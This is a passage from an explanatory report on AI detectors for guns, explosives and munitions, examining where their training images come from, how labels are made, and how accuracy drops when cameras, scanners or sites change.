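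Work at the US Army's armament research centre took another approach, which Buenfil (2016) describes in *Use of Pattern Recognition in Detection of Improvised Explosive Devices*. The system would watch people as they walk towards a guarded entrance, using cameras, thermal sensors, magnetometers and gait-analysis software to calculate a threat score for each person, each group and the whole area. Like the radar and gait projects that screened people for explosives, it would look for signs that someone was carrying a bomb.

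One part of the design could apply to roads. The software learns which parts of a scene stay the same and separates them from whatever moves. By detecting changes in this background, it could flag an abandoned bag or a place where someone has buried something. An operator would still have to decide whether the change mattered, since a discarded box and a planted bomb would both alter the scene.

Buenfil also wanted the system to raise an area's score after several moderately suspicious recent readings, in case several people were each bringing in part of a device. The increase would then fade, so that it did not build up into a false alarm. He planned to check the mathematics first, then simulate the sensors, then build a small prototype. The real data were classified, and the briefing gives no detection rate or false alarm rate.

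### Training on synthetic images

Munitions are rare in photographs and dangerous to handle, so developers may have too few real examples for training. VFRAME, a set of computer-vision tools for human rights researchers, started in 2017 as a prototype for finding illegal munitions in video of the Syrian conflict. According to Ars Electronica, VFRAME's developers could build detectors only for objects with thousands of examples, but most objects in conflict zones appear in a small number of videos, often from low-resolution cameras. OSMP, an online archive where analysts identify munitions in conflict images, lists 37 entries for cluster munitions.

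Harvey and LeBrun (2023), in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, explain how VFRAME dealt with this shortage for the 9N235 and 9N210, two nearly identical submunitions common in the Ukraine conflict. Only hundreds of photographs were available online, many of them duplicates, so the team took about 200 photographs of a real submunition, with its explosive removed, at a military disposal centre in Europe. Software combined these into a three-dimensional model accurate to less than a millimetre.

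The team generated more than 10,000 images from the model, with different lighting, ground, dirt, damage and camera lenses. Because the software placed the submunition in each scene, it could draw the label automatically. The team could include conditions they had seen in real photographs, such as a submunition stuck in soft ground with only some of its six tail fins intact.

A classifier trained on computer-generated images can learn their small artefacts along with the object. A test that uses only such images will not reveal the problem, because they contain the same artefacts. The team therefore also made full-size 3D-printed replicas, covered them in mud and photographed them outdoors with ordinary cameras. The replicas are hollow plastic, so nobody has to handle explosives to stage a scene.

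The test set contained 2,099 labelled submunitions. Of these, 1,328 came from photographs and video frames of replicas, alone or alongside real submunitions. Another 727 came from images of real, disarmed submunitions, and only 44 from social media. The detector found 2,076, missed 23 and produced 63 false detections, for a detection rate of 98.9% and a precision of 97.1%.

These results show that a detector trained on synthetic images can recognise real objects, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it works on footage that people upload from a war. The published totals don't show how many of the 23 misses were among the 44 social media examples. The detection rate there could be anywhere from 48%, if all the misses were in that group, to 100%, if none were. Harvey and LeBrun show successful detections in social media pictures, including one of a partly hidden submunition, but a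 few successes are not enough to establish the rate.

Harvey and LeBrun warn that their figures depend entirely on a test set that outsiders cannot inspect. They are working towards an independent committee that would certify shared test sets, because developers can otherwise claim high success rates too easily.

Meedan, a non-profit organisation that works with VFRAME, reports that the tools have processed about 3.5 million videos, and that one project found evidence of cluster munitions in around 1,000. Investigators could hardly have watched that many videos themselves. Like the alarm logs from schools, the count of videos with cluster munitions leaves out whatever the software missed.

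### What an alarm means to a deminer

The harm an error does depends on the job. An investigator searching an archive can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the picture, but a missed video is lost evidence. Harvey and LeBrun chose to ignore submunitions so badly broken that only a metal tube remained, because detecting every tube would give an investigator too many false alarms. They note that a clearance team would probably want to find those tubes.

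A false alarm on suspected land takes up a deminer's time, but the deminer can check it slowly with other instruments, and nobody is searched or has a gun drawn on them because of it. A missed mine can kill the next person to use the land, so the absence of an alarm is not enough to justify releasing it.

Suppose a surveyor thinks there is a 10% chance that a plot contains one surface mine, and a detector finds nothing there. If the detector finds such mines 67.5% of the time, the best rate on the US images, the chance that the plot is mined falls to about 3.5%. A surveyor who released 1,000 such plots would release about 35 that contained a mine. Taking more photographs might help, but if grass covers the mine, the detector may miss it in every photograph. If the mine were buried, finding nothing in a colour image would hardly change the original 10%.

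Mine-clearance organisations already release land in stages. They collect information about where mines may be, survey suspicious areas with instruments, then clear the places where the evidence calls for it. Lekhak and colleagues think image detectors could help set priorities and guide closer inspection, but reject relying on them alone to declare land safe. They suggest that a fast detector could flag locations for a slower, more robust detector or a human analyst to review, though they did not test this.

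Soldiers crossing a minefield need only one safe route, while a farmer needs the whole field to be safe. Steckenrider, Kim and colleagues, some of them at the US Military Academy at West Point, developed software that takes the positions of mines detected by a drone, allows for errors in the drone's own location, and plans a path between the mines. They tested it in simulations and flight trials. Like the farmer, the soldiers depend on the detector having found the mines, because the software cannot plan around a mine that is missing from its map.

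## Where the training footage comes from and what it leaves out

Most developers of gun detectors collect pictures that other people made for other purposes, because recordings of real shootings are scarce and making their own footage would mean filming armed people in working schools and stations. Developers of mine detectors can more easily make their own pictures by laying inert mines in a field and photographing them. Film studios, gun sellers and robbed shopkeepers have different reasons for recording a gun, and those reasons affect what a classifier can learn from the pictures.

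### Film stills and pictures from the web

The Internet Movie Firearms Database is a website that catalogues the guns in films, television series and video games. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have used its stills in at least two gun datasets. Film crews light and frame a gun so that the audience notices it, and contributors to the site then choose stills in which the gun's model is recognisable. By contrast, in the security footage of robberies that Yellapragada and colleagues examined, a handgun might cover only a few pixels, and the hand often hid everything but the barrel.

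Film stills also come without a matching set of harmless scenes. The harmless examples in one of the two datasets are random internet pictures of flowers, animals and similar subjects, so a program can tell them from the film stills without learning anything about guns.

Web searches for guns mostly return pictures taken to show the gun. In *Orientation Aware Weapons Detection In Visual Data*, Haq, Fraz and colleagues (2021) searched for phrases such as "gun with human" and deleted the results that had nothing to do with guns, which left no harmless scenes among their 6,400 images. Another team collected 9,100 images from online gun catalogues and advertisements. Sellers tend to photograph a gun from the side, close up, on a plain background. In *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020) point out that most public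 handgun datasets consist of pictures like these. Haq and colleagues tried to balance their collection with frames from videos of shop robberies, chosen for their poor picture quality, but do not say how many they included.

For *YouTube-GDD*, Gu, Liao and Qin (2022) searched YouTube for terms such as "gun", "shooting" and "weapons show", and downloaded about 500 videos, at high resolution where they could. They kept 5,000 frames from 343 of them. People upload such videos to show a gun or a session at a shooting range, so the frames contain 16,064 guns but only 9,046 people. About 83% of the labelled guns and people are large (more than 96 by 96 pixels). A school corridor, by contrast, has hundreds of people and almost never a gun.

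### Staged attacks and recorded crimes

Some researchers hire people to act out an attack in front of security cameras. This gives them the right camera angle and labels they can be sure of, but few locations. Yellapragada and colleagues describe two such collections, one of a mock attack filmed by three cameras and one of 250 videos with 41 backgrounds. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues thought the actors in the mock attack held unnatural poses.

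Researchers training a handgun detector found few clips of real security footage with handguns on YouTube, so they used 952 frames from 12 videos, mainly of target practice. They added 665 frames of one man holding a handgun in one room and 650 frames from the video game Watch Dogs 2. The detector uses body posture as an extra clue, and it learned how armed people hold themselves mostly from target shooters, one actor and animated characters.

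In *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) built UCF-Crime, a collection of videos of real incidents. Ten people searched YouTube and LiveLeak, another video-sharing site, in several languages for 13 kinds of event, including robbery, shooting and explosion. They removed pranks, edited videos, compilations, news reports, footage that did not come from a security camera, and videos in which the event was unclear. This left 950 videos of incidents, and they added 950 of normal activity.

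Removing unclear events makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases that are hardest for a detector and for the person checking its alarms. Before the researchers could select a video, the camera's owner had to keep and release the recording, and someone had to think it worth uploading. An attack that police prevented or the attacker abandoned leaves little to watch, so it is much less likely to reach YouTube.

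Yellapragada and colleagues took two frames per second from 57 robbery videos and 17 shooting videos in UCF-Crime, and kept 1,616 images. The average handgun in these images measures 16 pixels, compared with 47 in the mock attack. They added the images to the two staged collections for a total of 7,767, of which about 21% show real crimes. But the 1,616 images show at most 74 separate events, one per video, because neighbouring frames show the same person, gun and room.

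### Inside the 2021 gun dataset

Qi and colleagues published what they believed was the largest gun dataset available. The part for training a detector has 51,889 images with guns, mostly handguns, and 154,798 without.

The team began with stills from the film database. An existing gun detector drew rough boxes around the guns, and people then checked and corrected them. This is much faster than drawing every box by hand, but it can carry the existing detector's weaknesses into the new dataset. People checking the boxes will probably notice a misplaced box more easily than a gun with no box. The team did not report how many boxes people changed or added.

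Qi and colleagues next added images from earlier researchers' collections, removing by hand the many that duplicated the film stills. They left out most of one source, UCF-Crime, because its resolution was very low and unlike that of real cameras. Yellapragada and colleagues chose the same footage because it showed real crimes. Both choices are defensible, since a new camera does produce a sharper picture than an old robbery video. But Qi and colleagues' very large gun dataset contains very little footage of gun crime as a result.

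The team also put a few cameras in a private office and recorded roughly 2,000 images, equal to about 4% of the gun images. The room was real, but it was only one workplace, and the people with guns were presumably taking part in the project.

Qi and colleagues took 94,000 pictures of harmless scenes from ImageNet and COCO, two large collections of everyday photographs. Such pictures are plentiful and need no bounding boxes, but most look nothing like a person holding a gun. The team therefore added pictures of objects that its own cameras had wrongly flagged as guns, and found these very helpful in reducing false alarms.

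Collecting a detector's false alarms is an efficient way to find hard negatives, because each one shows something harmless that the detector mistook for a weapon. But the method only covers places where the cameras already run, so office cameras won't supply pictures of a school band or a building site. It also doesn't reveal guns that the detector missed. A retrained detector will make new mistakes, so developers have to keep collecting them.

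### Indian scenes

*Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (Mandal, Patra and Mahant, June 2026) reports that public weapon datasets contain few images of Indian public places. The datasets also concentrate on guns and knives, although violence in India often involves iron rods and sticks. The researchers filmed 15 indoor and outdoor scenes with a smartphone and picked out 336 frames showing iron, wooden or plastic rods. They added these to a public set of 7,623 gun and knife images.

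The new frames make up about 4% of the combined set and fill only part of the gap. The guns and knives still come from the public set, so the training data has almost no examples of a gun on an Indian street. The detector could also learn to associate Indian surroundings with blunt objects, because the two nearly always appear together in training.

After 100 passes through the training images, the detector's mean average precision was 91.9% for guns and 75.4% for blunt objects. Mandal and colleagues measured this on images from the same combined set. They also demonstrated the system on a live camera but gave no error rates for it. How well it would work on security cameras in an Indian station is therefore unknown.

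Most people who carry an iron rod or a wooden stick are using it for building or walking. The dataset gives every rod the same label whatever its use, so a separate vision-language model has to determine from the person's behaviour whether there is a threat.

### Ordinary people carrying ordinary things

People rarely publish security footage of someone taking out a wallet, so developers have to seek out images of harmless objects that resemble weapons, called hard negatives. The hard negatives that Dumitru and Spînu kept contain 2,071 phones, banknotes, wallets and cards, about one for every seven images in their merged set. Few gun datasets have as large a documented share, but it covers only those four kinds of object, with no category for umbrellas, tools or musical instruments.

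Some datasets have no harmless category. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) describes 15,251 images merged from two public sets, all of them in weapon categories: 5,080 of guns, 5,101 of heavy weapons such as rifles, and 5,070 of knives. A detector trained on these images can learn from the background around each weapon, but its training includes no scenes without a weapon.

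Even when harmless examples exist, they may come from very few places. Of the roughly 2,200 images in the CCTV-Gun set that show no handgun, 19 come from the real crime footage, five from one of the staged sets, and the rest from the three cameras that filmed the mock attack. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues trained part of their system to decide whether a hand was holding a gun. They took the empty hands from the same images as the armed ones, so many of the empty hands must have been the other hand of the person with the gun.

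Datasets also differ in what they count as a threat. Yellapragada and colleagues wanted to detect only handguns, so they treated the knives and shotguns in the mock attack as background. Haq and colleagues list two well-known shotguns, the Mossberg 500 and the Remington 870, as examples of pistols. Dumitru and Spînu put firearms, knives and baseball bats into a single "weapon" class. This avoids disputes over types of gun, but it also means that flagging a pupil who is carrying a bat to practice counts as a correct detection. Anyone who merges public datasets has to find and resolve these differences, or the same object will be labelled a threat in some images but not in others.

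The table compares the main public datasets and the combinations researchers have built from them. "Not counted" means the publication gives no figure.

| Dataset | Size | Sources | Real surveillance footage | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (detector part) | 206,687 images | Films, earlier datasets, office cameras, everyday photographs | Not counted | Not counted; 75% of images show no gun |
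| *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* | 15,251 images | Two public sets | Not counted | No such category |
| Dumitru and Spînu | 14,336 images | Two public sets | Not counted | About one object per seven images |
| Mandal and colleagues | 7,959 images | Public gun and knife set, phone videos | Not counted | No such category |
| Yellapragada and colleagues | 7,767 images | Staged attacks, recorded crimes | 21% | 13% of test images, some showing other weapons |
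| Haq and colleagues | 6,400 images | Web searches, films, robbery videos | Not counted | No such category |
| Gu and colleagues | 5,000 images | YouTube videos about guns | Not counted | Not counted |
| Sultani and colleagues | 1,900 videos | YouTube and LiveLeak | 100% | Not counted; half the videos show normal activity |

### Labelling what nobody can see

A person can usually label a gun in plain view by looking at it. Some cases are doubtful, and Gu and colleagues let their labellers mark an object as an "uncertain gun" for experts to decide later. If the weapon is under a coat, the label has to come from outside the picture, from a search, a confession or an explosion.

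The known examples of hidden devices are the ones that somebody found or that went off. If someone carries a device through a station and takes it home again, nobody records it, and the footage goes into the archive as an ordinary day. Some of the examples labeled "harmless" in such an archive may therefore be mislabeled, and nobody can tell which.

Even a few wrong labels can make a detector's test results misleading. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 clips, each of a different person entering a building. Guards found hidden guns on 20 of these people and missed guns on five others. Only five of the 99,980 clips labelled harmless are wrong, or 0.005%, but a fifth of all the guns are missing from the labels. A detector that finds only the 20 known guns will have a measured detection rate of 100%, although its true rate is 80%. A detector that finds all 25 will have the same measured rate and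 five extra "false" alarms, so the test will rank it lower.

Video labels can also put the start of a threat too late. Sultani and colleagues had several people mark where each event in the test videos begins and ends, and averaged their answers. If they mark an explosion as starting at the blast, the preceding minutes count as normal, even if a bag containing the bomb was already in view. The label also doesn't record the cause, which might have been a gas leak.

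Staging the footage solves the labelling problem because the researchers know who is carrying what. *DEF-YOLO* (Bhardwaj, Ramamoorthy and Goyal, 2025) describes a dataset of 6,000 thermal images for which volunteers hid guns, knives, cleavers and scissors in their clothes. The paper gives the number of volunteers as both 22 and 25. The volunteers sat or stood in various kinds of clothing, and the researchers varied the temperature and how long each weapon stayed hidden, so that some weapons showed up clearly and others barely. Five people then labelled the images by drawing boxes around the weapons.

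The volunteers were all aged 22 to 40 and following instructions, so their clothes and behaviour may differ from a real attacker's. The dataset's four categories are all weapons or possible weapons, with none for phones or wallets.

The datasets from other sensors that Bhardwaj and colleagues survey include more everyday objects. One terahertz collection has 3,157 images, 1,194 of them with a hidden object, and its categories include phones, water bottles and leather wallets. A millimetre-wave collection includes lipstick and baby cream. The largest collection they list has 1,059,231 X-ray images of luggage. Fewer than 1% show a prohibited item, which is much closer to the proportion at a real checkpoint. Luggage is also easier to label, because staff can open a bag and check.

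### Police records and footage from wars

Police video can provide footage of real weapons, but officers decide whom to stop and when to record. A search can confirm whether a person is armed, but people whom officers let pass get no confirmed label. If officers mostly search young men in certain districts, most confirmed weapons will come from young men in those districts, even if other people carry them too. A classifier trained on this video could learn the officers' selection, including any bias by age, neighbourhood or race, as it could from the decisions of airport behaviour officers.

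Random searches would not depend on an officer's suspicion, but they would find so few weapons that a useful dataset would require an enormous number of searches. The available footage is also limited to recordings that a police force or court decides to release. In UCF-Crime, "arrest" is one of the 13 kinds of abnormal event, so an officer's decision to arrest someone is enough to create an example, whether or not that person had done anything wrong.

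Armies and armed groups select footage even more heavily. They film attacks they have planned and have good reason to publish the successful ones, edited to show the explosion. Footage of failed devices or abandoned plans would weaken their message. A viewer may see a vehicle blow up without seeing the bomb, so the video is a poor example of what a hidden device looks like before it explodes.

Bystanders and investigators often record munitions that landed without exploding and stayed intact enough to photograph. Even these images are scarce, so the VFRAME team used synthetic ones for its submunition detector.

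### What vendors disclose

Companies that sell visual gun detection have more money for staging footage than most university groups. Omnilert trained its system on scenes from video game software and action films, and on thousands of hours of video of employees holding toy or real guns, according to *Draw a Gun, Trigger an Algorithm*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Another vendor, Arcarithm, photographed guns in front of a green screen and pasted them into scenes such as offices. It made 30,000 to 50,000 images of each of America's ten most popular rifles and handguns, at least 300,000 in all. Because these are many views of the same ten guns, the total is little indication of how varied the people or places are.

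ZeroEyes also uses green screens. In a post, ZeroEyes (2021) said it had built a laboratory to train its models on a wider variety of weapons, clothes, colours and lighting. An undated company page describes a space of 3,000 square feet (about 280 square metres) with 22 cameras, but a company representative told the podcast The Deep View that it had 5,000 square feet and about 100 cameras. Employees walk around with guns, and the company then replaces the green screen with pictures of its customers' buildings.

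This method addresses one weakness of the public datasets, because the detector trains on the corridors where it will work and on security-camera footage. The people in the pictures are still employees acting a part. The edges and lighting of a pasted figure may also differ from those of a person filmed there. The representative expected synthetic data to eventually make the laboratory obsolete.

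The product listing *ZeroEyes Gun Detection Technology* (2025) describes the training material as "real-world datasets". That could mean real guns in front of real cameras or footage of real incidents, which would be a much stronger claim. In *Trusted by Design*, ZeroEyes says it used one million training images and calls its data pipeline proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how many separate recordings the images come from or how many show harmless objects.

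Jacobs says in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the software was trained on more than 100 types of firearm and that the company has published little about its accuracy or false alarms. To judge how the detector will treat a clarinet, a school would need to know which harmless objects were in the training images, and whether people were carrying them the way pupils do, rather than how many types of firearm were included.

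## Why detectors fail when the scene changes

A detector's test score applies to images like those in the test. In a new building, the cameras, lighting, clothes and everyday objects differ somewhat from those in the training data, so the detector usually makes more mistakes. Engineers call this difference between training and use a distribution shift.

### Three forms of shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its label, where y = 1 means a threat and y = 0 means a harmless case. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image and label. A distribution shift exists when training and use differ in this distribution:

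P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(x) describes how common each kind of image is, and P(y | x) is the chance that a given image shows a threat. P(y = 1) is the base rate, and P(x | y) describes what threats and harmless cases look like. The three forms of shift differ in which part changes:

- **The images change (covariate shift).** P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. A school buys new cameras, or pupils put on winter coats. A gun is still a gun, but it may cover fewer pixels or appear against darker cloth. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out of Distribution Covariate Shifts* (2024) traces such changes to the surroundings and to the settings of the camera sensor.
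- **The share of threats changes (label shift).** P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Half the images in a laboratory test may show a pistol, while almost nobody in a school corridor carries one.
- **The meaning of a cue changes (concept shift).** P(y | x) changes because the same evidence now points to something else. Disturbed soil on a closed road may be a good reason to suspect a buried mine, but on a ploughed field it means very little.

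A label shift also changes P(y | x), since any given image is less likely to show a threat when threats are rarer. Concept shift usually refers to changes in P(y | x) that a new base rate cannot explain. Moving a detector from a laboratory to a railway station will probably cause all three kinds of shift at once.

Covariate shift can harm a classifier because the classifier estimates P(y | x) from a limited set of examples, and the estimate can be badly wrong for images unlike those examples. The shift would do no harm if the classifier had learned the correct P(y | x) for every possible image.

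### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature other than the threat itself that predicts the label in the training data. One example is the white background behind most of the pistols in an early training set by Olmos and colleagues. A test on pictures from the same source will not reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut predicts the label there too.

A 2017 handgun study describes the problem in unusual detail, with results for each training set tried. Its error counts are out of date because newer networks outperform the one it used. The first training set had 9,100 pictures from gun catalogues, tutorials and advertisements, with weapons ranging from pistols to tanks. The classifier trained on it found 32 of the 304 pistols in the test and flagged 191 harmless images.

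The classifier flagged harmless images about six times as often as pistols. If it had learned nothing, it would have flagged both at about the same rate, so it had probably learned to associate weapons with some cue that was more common in the harmless test images than in the pistol images. The team instead blamed the great variety of weapons.

For the second set, the team limited the weapons to pistols, shown in 751 pictures, and added 1,056 other pictures, some showing hands holding phones or pens. False positives fell to 11, which gave a precision of 89.91%, and the team blamed most of them on white backgrounds. But the classifier missed 206 pistols, so its detection rate was only 32.24%.

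"Most of 11" could mean as few as six images, which is little evidence for a diagnosis. The shortcut might also explain some of the missed pistols, since a pistol in a dark street lacks the white background, but the researchers did not test this. They could have pasted the same pistols onto different backgrounds and compared the scores.

Adding more kinds of harmless object did not solve the problem. False positives fell to five with 28 categories and were six with 102, but both classifiers still missed more than 200 pistols. The final detector found all 304 pistols but flagged 57 harmless images. It combined a new set of 3,000 pictures in varied settings with the region-proposal method, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

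Even this detector did much worse on video. Olmos and colleagues ran it on seven low-quality YouTube clips, six of them from films such as *Pulp Fiction*, and counted only pistols that a person could recognise. It found 889 of 1,923 overall, and between 11% and 60% in each clip. The researchers blamed poor light, low contrast, fast movement and pistols in the background. But an alarm requires detections in only five successive frames, and the detector raised one in 27 of 30 scenes that the team chose because the pistols were clearly visible.

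A much older story about a shortcut is less certain. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does very well on test photographs but fails in the field. Someone then notices that all the pictures with tanks show cloudy days and all the others show sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

Nobody has produced a report of this experiment. The writer Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found that they differ on basic details and that none can be traced to an original study. Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall of the electronics company Philco did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later recalled attending a talk at about that time and suggesting afterwards that the network had only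 learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones. If he remembered correctly, the story may have started as his objection, which someone later retold as a finding.

### Gun detectors on unfamiliar footage

Yellapragada and colleagues measured how well gun detectors transfer between the three collections in their dataset: a staged set filmed against 41 backgrounds, a mock attack filmed by three cameras, and video of real robberies and shootings. They trained five detectors on two of the collections and tested them on the third. For comparison, they trained and tested each detector within a single collection.

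The table shows the detectors' average precision, in per cent, for handguns in the real crime footage. All the detectors were pretrained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

| Detector | Trained on crime footage | Trained on staged footage only | Trained on staged, then crime footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 43.4 | 3.7 | 32.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 48.4 | 11.7 | 43.2 |
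| DetectoRS | 54.5 | 10.3 | 50.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (Swin-T) | 57.4 | 6.8 | 47.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (ConvNeXt-T) | 56.7 | 7.7 | 56.7 |

The detectors trained only on staged footage were nearly useless on the crime footage, although both came from security cameras. They also had trouble finding people, with an average precision of 16% to 64%, compared with 87% to 90% after training on crime footage. People are much larger than handguns, which suggests that poor picture quality caused much of the loss. The crime videos measure only 320 by 240 pixels, and a modern school camera would give a detector much more detail.

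The other two tests may be a better guide to a modern installation. On the staged set with 41 backgrounds, the detectors scored 48% to 61% for handguns, compared with 87% to 92% for detectors trained on that set. On the mock attack, the handgun scores were 16% to 27%, compared with 37% to 49%. In both tests, the detectors still found people well, scoring at least 83%, but lost about 30% to 56% of their handgun score.

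In each comparison, detectors that had not been trained on the crime footage were tested on all 1,616 images, while those that had were tested on only the 185 held back from training. If some of those 185 came from the same videos as the training images, they would show rooms and people already in the training data, which would make the gap look larger. But that could hardly explain a fall from 57% to 7%.

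Salazar González and colleagues, who made the mock-attack footage, trained a detector on computer-generated people with handguns, then adapted it with images from that footage (*Real-time gun detection in CCTV: An open problem*, 2020). Yellapragada and colleagues point out that the detector still needed a test on real crimes. Qi and colleagues, who built the much larger 2021 dataset, also reported no results from a separate site.

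### X-ray detectors on a different scanner

Moving a detector between X-ray machines changes the image in less obvious ways. In *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2022) use the term endogenous shift for differences that arise inside the imaging system, for example from its hardware or wear, and that people usually do not notice. Their dataset has 14,219 images from three machines, labelled for ten kinds of object, including knives, scissors, bottles, laptops and umbrellas. It contains no guns or explosives.

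*ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) reports results for a standard detector trained on one of these machines and tested on another. Its mean average precision ranged from 31% to 46% across the six possible pairs, with an average of 40%. Knives were the hardest category, at 16.5%, while laptops reached 87.4%. The overall average does not show how poorly the detector found knives, the most dangerous of the ten objects.

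*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) reports a difference in object size that may explain part of the difficulty. About 73% of the labelled objects from the first machine are large (more than 96 by 96 pixels), compared with 29% from the second, so a detector trained on the first machine has to detect many more small objects on the second. This size difference is fairly visible, even if the changes in colour and texture are subtle.

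Neither publication gives a score for training and testing on the same machine in this dataset, so the results show that detectors do poorly on an unfamiliar scanner, but not exactly how much the change of scanner lowers their performance. Medical imaging provides a more direct comparison. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) covers seven collections of MRI, CT and X-ray images, and a change of scanner manufacturer reduced performance in 11 of 14 settings.

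An airport that buys a detector based on published scores may have little idea how well it will work on the airport's own scanners. Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues note that research on finding prohibited objects in X-ray images relies heavily on a few large datasets. They also describe the first internationally recognised performance standard for such detectors, from the European Civil Aviation Conference. A common test makes products easier to compare, but an airport still needs results from its own scanner model.

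### Whether larger models have narrowed the gap

Some newer and larger models transfer better between scanners. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* compares ten detectors on six datasets. On the three-machine dataset, which tests detectors on unfamiliar machines, a large transformer called Co-DETR scored 65.3%, compared with 54.7% for YOLOv8, a common fast detector. Co-DETR's lead was only about one point, averaging 86.0% to YOLOv8's 84.9%, on the other five datasets, where training and test images came from the same collection.

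Model size alone does not explain the difference. DINO, another large transformer with the same image-processing network as Co-DETR, scored 56.0%, only slightly above YOLOv8. Three versions of YOLOv8 with modules designed for X-ray images scored lowest, at 41.6% to 44.6%. Co-DETR took 187 milliseconds to process an image, about 25 times as long as YOLOv8. That may be acceptable for a bag on a conveyor belt, but it would be expensive to run in a school with hundreds of live cameras.

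The newest X-ray study, *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), reports mixed results for a transformer that its developers tested on two unfamiliar datasets without further training. Its mean average precision fell by 5.4 percentage points on one and 12.2 on the other, modest losses compared with those in the gun tests. But on a stricter measure that rewards tighter boxes, the score fell from 80% to 42% and 50%.

The developers blame differences between scanners, which change an object's apparent size and proportions. A loose bounding box matters less than a missed weapon to an officer who will open the bag anyway. On a further dataset, where the detector only had to separate threats from harmless objects, it found 1,697 threats, missed 110 and raised 521 false alarms, a detection rate of about 94% and a precision of about 77%. The precision depends on the share of threats in that dataset.

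Outside security, *Boosting Domain Generalized and Adaptive Detection with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports on detectors built with the help of large image-generating models. Without images from the new setting, these detectors scored 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points higher than an earlier method on five benchmarks. When developers adapted them with such images, the gains were 1.7 to 7.9 points on three benchmarks. A strong pre-trained model thus helped fairly little in most of these tests, and helped more when combined with local data.

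Open-vocabulary detectors search for any object a user names, so a security team can add "crossbow" without collecting and labelling pictures of them. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* describes a system that applies such a detector, built for ordinary photographs, to X-ray images without retraining. The system compares objects with examples from the web and from X-ray collections. *STING-BEE* (2025) applies a vision-language model to baggage screening.

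A detector that can find objects from a new text label may still fail on images from a new camera. *ODOV Benchmark the Open Domain Open Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks cover either many categories in one kind of image or few categories in several kinds, and it introduces a benchmark with many categories and several kinds of image. None of these studies tested an open-vocabulary or vision-language model for guns on security footage from an unfamiliar site, so they cannot show how much such models would reduce failures there.

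### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune the detector by continuing its training on labelled images from the place where it will be used. In Yellapragada and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on crime footage raised the scores of detectors trained on staged footage from 4–12% to 32–57%, the largest gain from any remedy described here.

However, four of the five detectors did better when their training went straight from everyday photographs to crime footage, without the staged footage in between, and the fifth did equally well. On the set with 41 backgrounds, training first on the other gun images helped four of the five detectors, but by little more than a point. A vendor's large collection of gun images may therefore be less useful to a school than a small set from the school's own cameras.

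Collecting that set is difficult. The researchers fine-tuned on about 1,400 images, nearly all with handguns, and no school has that much footage of armed people in its corridors. A school would have to stage scenes with replica weapons when the building is empty, and the detector might then learn to associate an empty building with weapons. Harmless local images, such as a site's own false alarms, are much easier to collect, but Qi and colleagues gave no figures for how much theirs helped.

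Developers can also adapt a detector with unlabelled images from the new site, so nobody has to draw boxes around the objects in them. Heidari and colleagues did this with a method called ALDI++, which uses two copies of the detector, a student and a teacher. The student learns from labelled images from the old scanner. The teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, makes predictions on lightly altered images from the new scanner, and the student learns to reproduce those predictions on heavily altered versions of the same images.

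This adaptation raised the average score across scanner pairs from 40.2% to 56.4%, and each pair gained between 11 and 18 points. The score for knives rose from 16.5% to 41.4%, and for scissors from 26.5% to 56.8%. For umbrellas it fell from 85.2% to 77.1%, so a site would need to check each category after adaptation. With a more modern image-processing network, the average reached 72.5%, but Heidari and colleagues do not report how that network scored without adaptation, so some of the additional gain may have come from the network alone.

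Adaptation of this kind can also reinforce a detector's mistakes. If the teacher model misses a knife on the new scanner, the student model learns to ignore it. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that detectors adapted without access to the original training data remain biased towards it, and that errors build up as they learn from their own predictions.

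The scanner test was also favourable because the unlabelled images from each machine contained at least 10,000 of the objects that the detector had to find. A week of unlabelled video from a school would probably contain no guns, so the detector could learn what the corridors look like but not what a gun looks like in them.

A cheaper method is augmentation, in which developers add variety to the training images by changing their brightness, size or sharpness, or by combining several into one. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on everyday photographs, training at several image sizes raised the score by 1.0 percentage point and combining images added 0.8. Those tests used familiar kinds of image, so the effect at a new site could be larger or smaller. Digital changes may also be a poor imitation of real changes in lighting or camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out of Distribution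 Covariate Shifts* describes a benchmark that varies the actual lighting and camera settings for that reason.

Some systems do more than require repeated detections. *MULTICAST* (Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues, 2021) added a second detector that re-examines each suspected handgun, and a network that predicts the gun's next position from its last five. On 15 test videos, the combined system produced 80% fewer false alarms than the first detector alone. This works well for brief errors, such as those caused by a reflection. But both detectors were trained on the 2017 pistol images, and if both learned the same shortcut, they may repeat the same mistake in every frame.

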